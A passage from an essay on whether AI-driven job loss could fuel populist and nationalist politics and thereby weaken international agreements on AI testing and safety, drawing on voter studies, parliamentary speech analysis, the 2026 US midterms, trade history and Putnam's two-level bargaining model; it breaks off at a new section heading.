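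AI systems have improved rapidly since Tawil's paper appeared in April, which weakens the patient camp's doubts about capability and leaves its case resting more on slow adoption. A quarter of American workplaces use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reports, and adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. The job figures for 2026 still fit the patient view better than the alarmed one, apart from the gap among young workers. Tawil warns that both views could come true in turn, with years of slow change followed by an abrupt collapse in demand for workers once some bottleneck disappears.

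Slow change would not rule out a political reaction, as the routine workers who kept their jobs showed.

### The two-point conjecture

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that a real populist backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and a clear public narrative blames AI. By backlash it means concrete demands for punitive policies, rather than general anxiety. This is a conjecture, and the essay calls the two-point threshold arbitrary and speculative.

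The threshold is based on how unemployment affects elections. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the president's party's vote share by about one point, so a two-point change in unemployment would have been enough to reverse the 2024 result. Starting from 4.0%, the threshold would be 6.0%, or about 3.4 million more people out of work. The essay cites economists who expected unemployment of about 5%, and 6% in 2030 if AI progressed rapidly.

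The calculation shows how much unemployment could be enough to change who wins an election, not how much would make voters demand limits on AI or on foreigners. It also implies that voters punish whoever is in office. The governing party in the United States currently supports tariffs, so a rise in unemployment before 2028 could remove economic nationalists from power there. In a country with a pro-trade government, the same reaction could bring them to power.

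The unemployment rate may also understate displacement. If AI mainly reduces hiring, and discouraged applicants stop looking for work, displacement could become large without raising the rate by two percentage points.

Trade history gives the conjecture mixed support. The effect of Chinese imports on House seats first appeared in 2010, after the financial crisis had doubled national unemployment. But the counties most exposed to Mexican goods had turned heavily Republican by 2000, when unemployment was about 4%. Job losses concentrated in a few places can evidently change votes there even when the national economy is doing well. Losses spread across large cities may change votes only after a national downturn.

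## How are voters and parties reacting to AI and work so far?

Two studies of European voters reach opposite conclusions about whether people in AI-exposed jobs support the populist right. There is clearer evidence that radical-right politicians in parliaments have mostly treated AI as something their country should adopt, whereas many of their parties treated imports as a threat. American voters turned against the AI industry in 2026, but mainly over data centres and regulation.

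### Exposed workers and the populist right

In *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, Padilla used European Social Survey data from 26 countries and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. Padilla measured exposure by comparing the capabilities described in AI patents with the tasks in each occupation.

Padilla also used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third. The results suggested that exposed workers moved to the radical right because they blamed migration for their situation and trusted politics less. This would be the same kind of blame misattribution that Wu described among workers at risk from older machines, but among office workers. Mediation analysis depends on strong assumptions, and it can mislead if some unmeasured trait,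 such as a gloomy temperament, makes people both distrust politicians and vote for the radical right.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) found the opposite in western Europe. People in exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall argues that many of these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid without much greater risk to their jobs. A solicitor who expects to earn more by drafting contracts twice as fast has little reason to want higher unemployment benefits, and so would avoid the left and the populist right, which increasingly promises generous welfare.

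This explanation depends on workers staying optimistic. The same solicitor might vote differently if the firm stopped promoting juniors. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, reported the same pattern in August 2025, before AI layoffs surged in May 2026.

### How the two results could both be right

The studies may disagree because they count different people as exposed. One widely used index scores occupations by how many of their tasks AI applications can also perform. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) reports that the most exposed occupations on that index include education managers, psychologists and lawyers, while house builders, gardeners and roofers are among the least exposed. An index built from patents may count other workers as exposed. For example, a patent on a camera that spots cracked bottles raises the score of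 a factory inspector, who might score very low on an index centred on language and reasoning.

A hypothetical country with three occupations of equal size shows how much this could matter:

| Occupation | Radical-right vote | Score on a patent index | Score on a language index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspectors | 16% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Clerks | 12% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lawyers | 6% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Workers more exposed to AI are more likely to vote for the radical right when exposure is measured with the patent index, but less likely to when it is measured with the language index. The votes are the same in both cases, but the indices rate workers' exposure differently. Adjusting for education and income would narrow the disagreement but might not remove it.

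An index can also combine workers whom AI helps with workers whom it replaces. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, which also uses the European Social Survey, separates exposure from complementarity, the degree to which AI would assist a worker rather than replace them. People in jobs with high exposure and high complementarity were less likely to support redistribution and right-wing populists, which matches Lall's result. People in jobs with high complementarity but low exposure were more likely to support both, perhaps because AI could help them in principle but they see others getting the benefit. Over the past two decades, the first effect has weakened and the second has grown stronger, so the balance could shift towards Padilla's result.

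Padilla's surveys took place between 2016 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about how people react to generative AI. The result must reflect older kinds of AI or some lasting feature of the exposed occupations.

The countries also differ in what a vote for right-wing populists means. A sample of 26 European countries must include some outside western Europe, and right-wing populists governed Hungary and Poland for most of those years. Voting for them there meant supporting the government, while in Germany or Sweden a vote for the radical right was usually a protest against the government.

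### Graduates who expect to be replaced

*Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* uses a survey that asked people directly about their risk of being replaced, rather than estimating it with an index. The survey covered 27 countries, and the analysis used about 23,400 people who were working or intended to work. About a third of graduates, and about the same share of people without degrees, thought a robot, software or AI was likely to replace them within five years.

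Graduates who felt vulnerable were about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support right-wing populists. They were also about 2 points less likely to support the left, but this difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis, only in versions with fewer adjustments.

Among people without degrees, feeling vulnerable made no significant difference to support for right-wing populists. This is surprising because the studies of robots found a reaction among less educated workers. People may misjudge their own risk, or worried factory workers may have switched to the radical right years earlier. The survey ran in October and November 2022, so it too predates ChatGPT's release.

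Inglese's research tests cause and effect better because it follows the same British people from 2017 to 2024. Inglese used job advertisements and exposure scores to estimate how much AI threatened the jobs that graduates in each of 18 fields of study usually take. Students who chose a subject before December 2022 could hardly have known which fields ChatGPT would threaten, so if graduates in the threatened fields changed their views afterwards and others did not, AI is a plausible cause.

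Graduates in threatened fields moved very slightly to the left and became very slightly keener on redistribution. In the largest estimate, one standard deviation more exposure moved people about 0.04 points on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. The results also varied across the three exposure indices Inglese tried. In the analysis built around ChatGPT's release, only one index showed a significant gain for the Labour Party, of about one percentage point. None showed a significant effect on support for Reform UK, Britain's main radical-right party.

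Labour was in opposition for most of this period, and Inglese thinks the pattern looks more like voting against the government than a turn to the far right. These are early results from a workshop, and the threatened graduates had less than two years to react. But these results cast some doubt on the 3-point difference among graduates in the 27-country survey, because comparing people with their earlier selves removes the influence of stable traits such as pessimism.

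### Is AI more acceptable than offshoring?

*Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025) directly compared attitudes to generative AI and offshoring as causes of job loss. The 6,000 participants, in the United States and Canada, judged scenarios in which one or the other changed the number of jobs and the price of goods. The study was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of each scenario to estimate how much each one affects people's judgments.

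Participants preferred AI to offshoring, and this preference was clearest among Democrats, while Republicans and Canadians were more divided. In every scenario, people cared at least as much about prices as about jobs. A company that replaces 100 workers with software and cuts its prices may therefore face less anger than one that moves the same 100 jobs abroad.

The result on prices suggests that cheaper goods could limit a backlash against AI, but only if people notice the savings and know that AI caused them. Participants in the experiment were told what happened to prices, whereas a customer whose insurance bill is £15 lower because an AI system processes the claims would not learn this from the bill.

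Beliefs about who gains from AI already differ sharply among people in the United States and Canada. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and three co-authors asked 6,056 people how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, then grouped them by their answers. The groups ranged from those who expected AI to help both workers and consumers to those who expected it to replace workers and harm consumers.

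Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that people optimistic about AI favoured helping workers adapt, for example through retraining. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay job losses, which could include strict regulation or bans on some systems. These beliefs followed existing party loyalties, so politicians could use them without creating a new division. But the policies meant to delay job losses are limits on AI, which a government can impose without tariffs or border measures.

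### Can a speech turn worry into action?

People who worry about AI may still do nothing about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether politicians could change that, using a survey of 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians from October and early November 2024.

Among participants who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign a petition on the subject. Other participants first read a statement by a fictional politician. An optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for innovation, a pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one combined the two.

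| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a politician would use to start a backlash, made people want intervention without making them more or less willing to sign a petition. Intentions also predicted behaviour poorly, since only about 3% of the whole sample signed a petition on the website.

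The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. Optimists became more worried about jobs after reading the pessimistic statement, and pessimists became less worried after reading the optimistic one. This is unusual for a political issue, and it may explain why parties have found little advantage in making AI a central theme. However, views became more polarised among people over 65, people neither working nor studying, and people in jobs highly exposed to AI. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effect on policy preferences had disappeared.

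The experiment leaves out much of what a nationalist campaign would include. Its politician had no party, and in the pessimistic statement he or she promised workers a fair transition and blamed no one. Voters would also hear a real campaign's message many times. The result is decent evidence that gloomy predictions about AI are not enough to mobilise people, but the experiment did not test what would happen if a well-known politician tied those predictions to immigrants or foreign companies.

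### What parties say in parliament

The best evidence on parties comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave*, in which Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used keywords in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. A language model then identified 5,317 that linked AI to work, and recorded whether each speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker proposed. The model and a human coder agreed on relevance in 98% of the 538 cases they both judged.

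| Proposed response | Share of all mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling AI | 55.2% | Public investment, infrastructure, help for firms to adopt AI |
| Regulation | 21.8% | Safeguards at work, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lifelong learning, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

These are shares of the responses mentioned in the 5,317 speeches on AI and work, and one speech could mention two. Even in early 2026, only about one parliamentary speech in 175 dealt with AI and work. Much of the talk of regulation had little to do with office workers. Copyright and the protection of creative industries made up 36% of it, and safeguards against job loss 27%.

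Parties differed most in how they described AI. Among speeches that took a clear view, radical-left politicians called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten, while conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right politicians called it an opportunity in 80% to 86%. Social democrats described threats and opportunities about equally often but still leaned towards enabling AI.

Radical-right politicians were only slightly more likely than conservatives to mention a threat from AI, even though several studies, including Anelli and colleagues' work on robots, had linked automation to support for radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI fits the radical right's existing language about national strength and the danger of falling behind, while stronger workplace rules and more power for employees fit it less well.

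Governing parties were more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties, after adjusting for ideology, country and year. A radical-right party that criticises AI in opposition might therefore become friendlier to it in office, but this comparison does not show that taking office changes a party's views.

Parallel surveys of 1,100 local Canadian politicians and 5,510 of their constituents, reported in *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, found that the two groups differed systematically in how they expected AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. Battiston and colleagues worry that a gap between what the public wants and what politicians offer could discourage people from taking part in politics. Chueri and Törnberg are more cautious about such a gap, because studies of voters and studies of speeches cover different countries and years.

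### Why this is a problem for the analogy with trade

Voters in regions hurt by Chinese imports could choose a radical-right party that promised to shield them from imports. Few radical-right parties in parliament seem to promise to shield workers from AI. A voter who wants limits on AI would mostly have to choose the radical left, which gained much less than the radical right from earlier economic shocks. AI could therefore cause job losses without strengthening any party that combines nationalism with opposition to AI.

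The radical right could still gain from AI job loss by campaigning on other issues. It seems to have won votes because of robots although its politicians hardly mentioned them, and Padilla's result suggests that exposed workers may also blame migration. An accountant who loses work to software could vote for a party that promises both to deport migrants and to build more data centres. AI job loss would then strengthen economic nationalism, but the nationalists would want to speed up AI.

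Party positions can also change quickly. The Republican Party had long supported free trade when it nominated Donald Trump, a critic of free trade deals, in 2016. Parliamentary speeches from before May 2026, when few voters had lost work to AI, are weak evidence about what parties will say after large layoffs. The United States was among the countries whose speeches on AI and work leaned most strongly towards opportunity, but by autumn 2026 Democratic groups were attacking Republicans for being too friendly to the AI industry.

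### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the campaign, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Groups that oppose strict regulation, which received money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, spent about $27.9 million, and groups that want more safeguards spent $44.4 million. Most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

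In late October a Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of advertising against Republican incumbents in four swing districts, according to *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026). The advertisements attacked them for voting in 2025 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on states regulating AI, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In polls the group commissioned, voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points. Voters also wanted data centres to cover utility costs and AI companies to be liable for harm. The advertisements were about who may regulate AI, and they cast American politicians and companies as the villains.

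All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together eventually targeted lost. This is weak evidence that the advertisements worked, because Republicans in swing districts were losing across the country. Exit polls are not much better evidence that AI changed votes. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people can call many issues major without any of them changing their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role, arguing that anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

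Local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding only on data centres. According to Gage, 40 of 41 measures across ten states went against the industry. But people can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills or noise without worrying about their jobs, so these results are evidence of hostility to the industry, but weak evidence of how voters are reacting to job loss.

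In the election, the party of a president who supports tariffs lost heavily, and the campaigns that made AI an issue blamed companies at home. This does not support the idea that anger about AI automatically helps nationalists, but the election was a poor test, since the nationalists were in office and voters often punish whoever governs.

### Bills that link AI to offshoring

In July 2025 US Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which addresses both offshoring and AI job loss. A company would have to warn the Labor Department 120 days before moving a call centre abroad. The department would put the company on a public list, and the company would lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans. Agents would have to disclose their location and any use of AI, and callers could ask for a person in the United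 States. The department would also track call-centre jobs lost to AI.

The bill would penalize a company for moving 500 jobs from Ohio to Manila, but a company that replaced the same 500 people with software would mainly have to disclose it and keep some staff available. This difference is consistent with legislators finding it easier to punish relocation than automation. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so support for such measures extends beyond the nationalist right.

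Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, proposed the HIRE Act in September 2025. It would place a 25% tax on payments by American companies to foreign workers and firms for services that benefit American consumers, and would spend the revenue on training Americans. The tax could lead companies to replace workers with AI sooner. Suppose a contractor in Manila costs an American company $20,000 a year, an American AI system that does the same work costs $22,000, and an American employee costs $45,000. Without the tax, the company would choose the contractor. With it, the contractor would cost $25,000, so the company would choose the AI system, and the contractor would lose the job without an American getting it.

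Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. Any bill the present Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which should help Gallego's bill more than Moreno's, but either would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

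## How does economic nationalism at home weaken agreements abroad?

A country can pass an outsourcing tax on its own, but an international agreement has to be acceptable in every country that joins it, so nationalist politics in one country can be enough to prevent it. There is good evidence that import competition makes legislators more protectionist on trade, but much weaker evidence that it turns them against other kinds of agreement, except where the partner is China.

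### Bargaining at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a head of government bargains with foreign leaders and also with legislators, ministries, unions and industries at home. A concession that makes sense in the foreign negotiation may be a political mistake at home.

Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that a deal needs to take effect, whether or not anybody votes. If unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, they have in effect refused to ratify it.

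A government's win-set is the range of international deals it could get accepted at home. People at home can only accept or reject a deal, because any amendment would reopen the talks. They therefore compare the deal with having no agreement, not with the deal they would like best. An agreement is possible only if the governments' win-sets overlap.

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, want to build a joint centre for testing AI models and have to divide the cost. Northland's parliament would pay up to 60% of it. Southland's would too, so it would accept any deal in which Northland pays at least 40%. The win-sets overlap where Northland pays between 40% and 60%, and if the governments split the difference, each pays half.

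Northland's banks and insurers then replace thousands of clerks with AI. A nationalist party gains support by asking why money is going abroad while Northlanders lose their jobs, and members of other parties start to fear losing their seats. Parliament lowers its limit to 50%, then to 35% after another round of layoffs.

| Most that Northland would pay | Northland's share in deals that both parliaments would accept | Northland's share if the governments split the difference |
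|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% to 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% to 50% | 45% |
| 35% | None | No deal |

At 35% the talks fail, although both governments still want the centre and nobody in Southland has changed their mind about anything.

### When a narrow win-set is an advantage

When Northland's limit fell from 60% to 50%, its share of the cost fell too. Decades before Putnam, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that negotiators can gain from being visibly unable to make concessions. During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators.

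Economic nationalism can therefore get a country better terms, as long as it doesn't push the country's limit past what the other side will accept. But neither side knows exactly where the other's limit is. Northland's negotiator has a reason to exaggerate parliament's hostility, and Southland has a reason to doubt the claim. If Southland holds out for 50% when Northland's parliament would accept no more than 45%, the talks can fail even though a deal at 42% would have passed in both countries.

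### Who would bother to oppose an agreement on AI?

The example assumes that layoffs make parliament less willing to pay for a testing centre, even though the centre puts nobody out of work. Putnam gives two reasons why this could happen. First, people who would lose little from having no agreement are harder to persuade, and a clerk who has just lost a job may see little benefit in testing AI models with foreigners. Second, opposition depends on who takes part. Trade deals mobilise the industries they would hurt, while international monetary talks mobilise few people, partly because the subject is complicated. An agreement on evaluation standards is probably more like a monetary agreement, with few people opposing or defending it.

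An issue becomes politicised when parties and the public start to argue about it. This often brings in people who don't mind if the talks fail, and Putnam thinks it reduced both sides' room to bargain over the Panama Canal. In *Politicizing International Cooperation*, De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021) say politicisation depends on how the public argues about the issue, whether political entrepreneurs take it up, and whether the political system gives them an opening. A political entrepreneur is a politician who tries to gain by raising an issue that others neglect.

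These conditions were in place for Brexit, where the UK Independence Party campaigned for years to leave the EU and a referendum gave it a chance to succeed. They are mostly missing for agreements on testing AI. De Vries and her co-authors also found that politicisation can stabilise cooperation as well as weaken it, so an AI agreement that became well known would not necessarily become unpopular.

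### How members of Congress voted

Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, found that competition from Chinese imports made members of the US House of Representatives more protectionist on trade bills between 1990 and 2010. It did not change their votes on other bills.

Competition from China also had no effect on whether members won re-election, faced a challenger from their own party, or lost the seat to the other party. Feigenbaum and Hall think members protected themselves by changing their votes on trade. If so, a member who has opposed a trade deal to please a factory town has little need to oppose a safety agreement too. This is the most direct evidence on whether protectionism spreads, and it counts against the idea that it does.

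But very few of those other bills concerned agreements with foreign countries. If members changed their votes on ten foreign policy bills out of a thousand, the average would hardly move. *From Tiananmen to outsourcing* suggests that such a change occurred, since it found that Chinese import competition encouraged legislators from hard-hit districts to take positions hostile to China. The choice of partner may therefore matter more than the subject of an agreement. This kind of hostility could seriously threaten an American agreement with China on testing AI, but would pose little threat to the same agreement with Japan.

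Voters in places that lost factories don't seem to want less cooperation in general. In *People not Places*, Ansolabehere and Aviña (2025) combined about 642,000 American survey responses from 2006 to 2023 and compared people's views with their area's exposure to Chinese imports and loss of factory jobs. They found almost no relation between either one and views on trade, immigration, international cooperation or the use of the military. They conclude that the backlash against globalization comes from polarization over these issues rather than a general swing in opinion.

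This study has a very large sample, but it reports simple associations over a long period, so it could miss a reaction that lasted only a few years after a factory closed. It also measures what people think, but not how much they care about the issue. A member of Congress may respond to 2% of voters who vote on trade alone, even if the average voter in the district has ordinary views. Still, if local job losses don't turn people against cooperation by themselves, a politician would have to persuade them that the two are connected.

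### Votes without jobs

The trade war of 2018 and 2019 suggests that voters may reward nationalist policies even when they fail, which gives politicians less reason to avoid them. In under two years, the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1% to 21.0%, and the average Chinese tariff on American goods from 8.0% to 21.8%. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2025) compared 722 local labour markets by how much the tariffs protected their industries.

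The tariffs had no significant effect on employment or earnings, even by 2023. Protected industries sold more, but mainly by raising prices and investing more capital, and they did little extra hiring. Foreign retaliation reduced employment at first, especially in farming, and the government paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation.

The tariffs nevertheless helped Donald Trump. At the average level of exposure, they raised his share of the two-party vote in the 2020 and 2024 elections by 0.88 percentage points, with a wide margin of error of roughly 0.1 to 1.6 points. The gains were concentrated in places that Chinese imports had hurt in the 2000s. People in protected places were no more likely than others to know about the tariffs or to say that their incomes had risen. Autor and his colleagues suggest that some voters doubted the tariffs would help the economy but liked the attempt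 to confront foreign competition.

Studies of the 2018 midterm elections found that the trade war lost Republicans votes because retaliation hurt them more than protection helped. The political reward for protection may therefore come slowly, or may have gone mainly to Trump personally.

If voters reward a leader for confronting foreigners regardless of the results, a leader could also gain by leaving an AI agreement that was working well. But a tariff at least promises to protect jobs, and it is less clear which voters would reward a president for leaving a network of testing laboratories.

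### Refusing to ratify

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block one. Nationalists can therefore stop an AI treaty by holding that many seats, or by having enough influence to frighten senators from other parties. This makes the fourth step of the chain easier to complete for a treaty than for a domestic law.

Governments can avoid the problem by making informal agreements. The American and British AI institutes tested a model together in 2024 without needing a Senate vote. But a later administration can also drop an informal agreement without the legislature's approval.

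Legislatures have often refused to carry out what negotiators promised on trade. In the 1960s the United States agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of calculating customs duties that favoured American producers, but Congress did not approve the change. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases like this, where a government breaks a promise because people at home will not let it keep it.

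### Leaving, or threatening to

Withdrawal is rare and hasn't become more common, though it gets the most attention. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from other members', and when they were losing power and expected a weaker bargaining position later.

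Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict withdrawal from international organizations, and many nationalist governments never leave one. In the United States, presidents of both parties have withdrawn. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports seven US withdrawals under Democratic presidents and six under Republicans since the Second World War.

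Whether nationalism is linked to withdrawal depends partly on how nationalism is measured. Scores that experts assign to governments after the fact show a link, but an expert may call a government nationalist partly because it withdrew. Scores based on party platforms are therefore probably a fairer test, and they show no significant link.

A more important limit is that the data cover only formal organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They therefore leave out the first Trump administration's withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement, the nuclear deal with Iran, a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights. Agreements on AI have so far looked more like these four than like the World Bank, so the finding is less reassuring for AI.

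Most threats to leave international organizations are a bargaining tactic. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of them, and about half of the states that do leave later return. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The union's rates had made it cheap for Chinese sellers to post small parcels to American customers. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, and the United States stayed.

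The postal dispute shows that protectionists can target even a technical body if it affects import prices. A body that sets AI evaluation standards could become a target in the same way if its tests determined which countries' models could enter a market.

Threats to leave international organisations can also win votes at home. In four survey experiments during the first Trump administration, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that Republicans tended to favour candidates who proposed leaving imperfect organisations, while Democrats tended to oppose them. Describing a withdrawal as good for American interests raised support for it, mainly among independents. A large share of the public still wanted to stay.

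### The recent American withdrawals

In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of these are formal organisations, out of about 90 that the country belongs to. Those it is leaving include the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. It kept its seat in the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

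In September 2026 the United States also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before (Lee, 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*). The administration accuses the bodies it is leaving of exceeding their mandates, being inefficient or failing to adapt to American policy. It had stopped participating in the UN Human Rights Council in February 2025 because of what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism (UNN, 2026, *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council*).

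None of these explanations mentions jobs. Official reasons are not always the real ones, and the same administration raised tariffs in the name of American workers, so the two policies may appeal to the same voters. But the list of bodies matches disagreements about development, the environment and gender much more closely than it matches job losses. These withdrawals show that a nationalist government may leave international bodies, but they are weak evidence that job loss makes it do so.

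### Withholding money and support

A government can weaken an organisation without leaving it. The United States has delayed or withheld its dues to the United Nations, and has blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which cannot hear cases without them. These steps required no treaty vote or waiting period, and attracted less attention than a withdrawal would have.

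Governments can also stop funding international bodies to save money, without being hostile to them. Canada left three organisations in the early 2010s after passing an austerity budget. If AI displaced many workers, governments would have to spend more on unemployment benefits and would collect less income tax, and a few million pounds for foreign laboratories would be easy to cut. An AI testing network may be especially vulnerable because it depends on a small number of expensive specialists.

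### Tying an agreement to tariffs

Linking two issues can make agreement easier. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to end its controls on domestic oil prices. Each promise was difficult at home, but each government included people who already wanted the policy and could use foreign pressure to win the argument. The governments kept nearly all of the promises.

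The same technique can fail when the linked issue is tariffs. Suppose that 45 of 100 legislators support an agreement on AI safety, and another ten would support it if the other country also lowered its tariffs on their farmers' exports. The agreement would then pass with 55 votes. But the other country wants lower tariffs in return, and 15 of the original supporters, who represent factory districts, refuse. That leaves 40 votes, fewer than the agreement had alone. Economic nationalism makes this loss of votes more likely because it increases the number of legislators who cannot vote for lower tariffs.

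Linking an AI agreement to trade also exposes it to later trade disputes. A government that accepts safety inspections in return for lower tariffs has a reason to stop the inspections if the tariffs go back up.

### Losing partners' trust

Governments may avoid a deal with a country whose legislature seems likely to reject it, even if they trust its leader. Between 1985 and 1987, West German officials held back from economic coordination partly because they doubted that President Reagan could get a smaller budget deficit through Congress. Nationalist gains in one country can thus discourage others from negotiating with it, even before it has broken a promise.

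Powerful states can also lead others to leave international bodies. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left within five years, though they may have left because they shared Britain's complaints. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) reports that American pressure on the court, to which the United States has never belonged, led other countries to leave.

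Most withdrawals from international organisations don't lead other members to leave, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas are sceptical of any general link between withdrawals and the collapse of organisations, though the departure of a founding member does raise the risk. Sometimes the remaining members make more progress without the state that left. The two researchers suggest that the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization may have helped the others to agree a binding pandemic treaty. Similar progress on AI would be less reassuring, because a safety agreement without the United States would leave out many of the companies that build the most capable models.

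### Do security and technical agreements survive a trade war?

Trade conflict alone does not seem to rule out agreements. The United States and China kept tariffs of about 20% on each other's goods from early 2020 until the end of Joe Biden's presidency. In 2024, during that trade war, the two governments stated that humans should control nuclear weapons. This is a weak test, because neither side had to give anything up to make the statement. The United States left the missile treaty during the same trade war, but it blamed Russian violations, and Russia was not the main target of its tariffs.

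Geopolitical rivalry has done more damage than economic nationalism. Withdrawals from international organisations peaked between 1935 and 1940, as the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. They peaked again between 1949 and 1952, when the Soviet Union and its neighbours left the World Health Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization and Interpol. Practical work on vaccines and crop diseases did not stop members from leaving once they had divided into two camps.

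Rivalry can also lead a state to rejoin an international body. The United States rejoined UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation, in 2023, partly because it did not want China to gain more influence over global standards in its absence. A nationalist government could stay in a body that sets AI standards for the same reason, although it might use its seat to obstruct rivals.

Job loss is most likely to cause a safety agreement to fail by creating hostility toward a particular country. Workers who blame China for losing their jobs may elect politicians who distrust China on everything, including AI. The voting record in Congress offers some support for this, but American suspicion of China also has military causes, and nobody has measured how much of it comes from lost jobs.

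### Governments without competitive elections

China has no nationalist opposition that could win an election, so the fourth step of the chain cannot happen there in its usual form. But Putnam stresses that ratification does not have to be democratic. In 1930 the Japanese armed forces claimed that the constitution gave them a special role in approving a naval treaty. In China, the people whose consent matters probably include senior Communist Party leaders, the ministries, the military and perhaps the largest technology firms.

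China's leaders worry about job loss because they fear unrest. In July 2018, the month the first American tariffs aimed specifically at China took effect, the Communist Party's Politburo put stable employment first in a list of six economic priorities. In August 2023, after youth unemployment passed 21%, the statistics office stopped publishing the figure for several months.

This concern could push China's leaders either way in a negotiation. They might make concessions abroad to protect export jobs, or refuse concessions to avoid looking weak to an anxious public. They can also respond to job losses before they become a political problem, for example by telling state-owned firms to keep their staff. The studies of legislators and voters don't help answer this question because they cover countries with competitive elections.

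A Chinese leader who accepts an agreement can probably carry it out, which reduces the risk of involuntary defection. But foreign negotiators cannot see how the Chinese leadership is divided, whereas they can count votes in the US Senate. They may therefore not believe a Chinese negotiator who truthfully says that Beijing would never accept a proposal.

China's government can also try to influence voters in other countries. Its tariffs during the trade war seem to have targeted Republican areas of the United States. Autor et al. cite research showing that both Republican and Democratic voters saw the tariffs as interference in American elections. Pressure meant to widen another government's win-set, the range of agreements it can get approved at home, can narrow it instead.

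China could also set off this chain of events in other countries without becoming more nationalist itself. If AI displaced millions of Chinese office workers and the government supported factories to employ them, the factories would probably export much of the extra output. Those exports would compete with workers abroad, who could vote for nationalist policies in response.

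## Which AI agreements could job loss put at risk?

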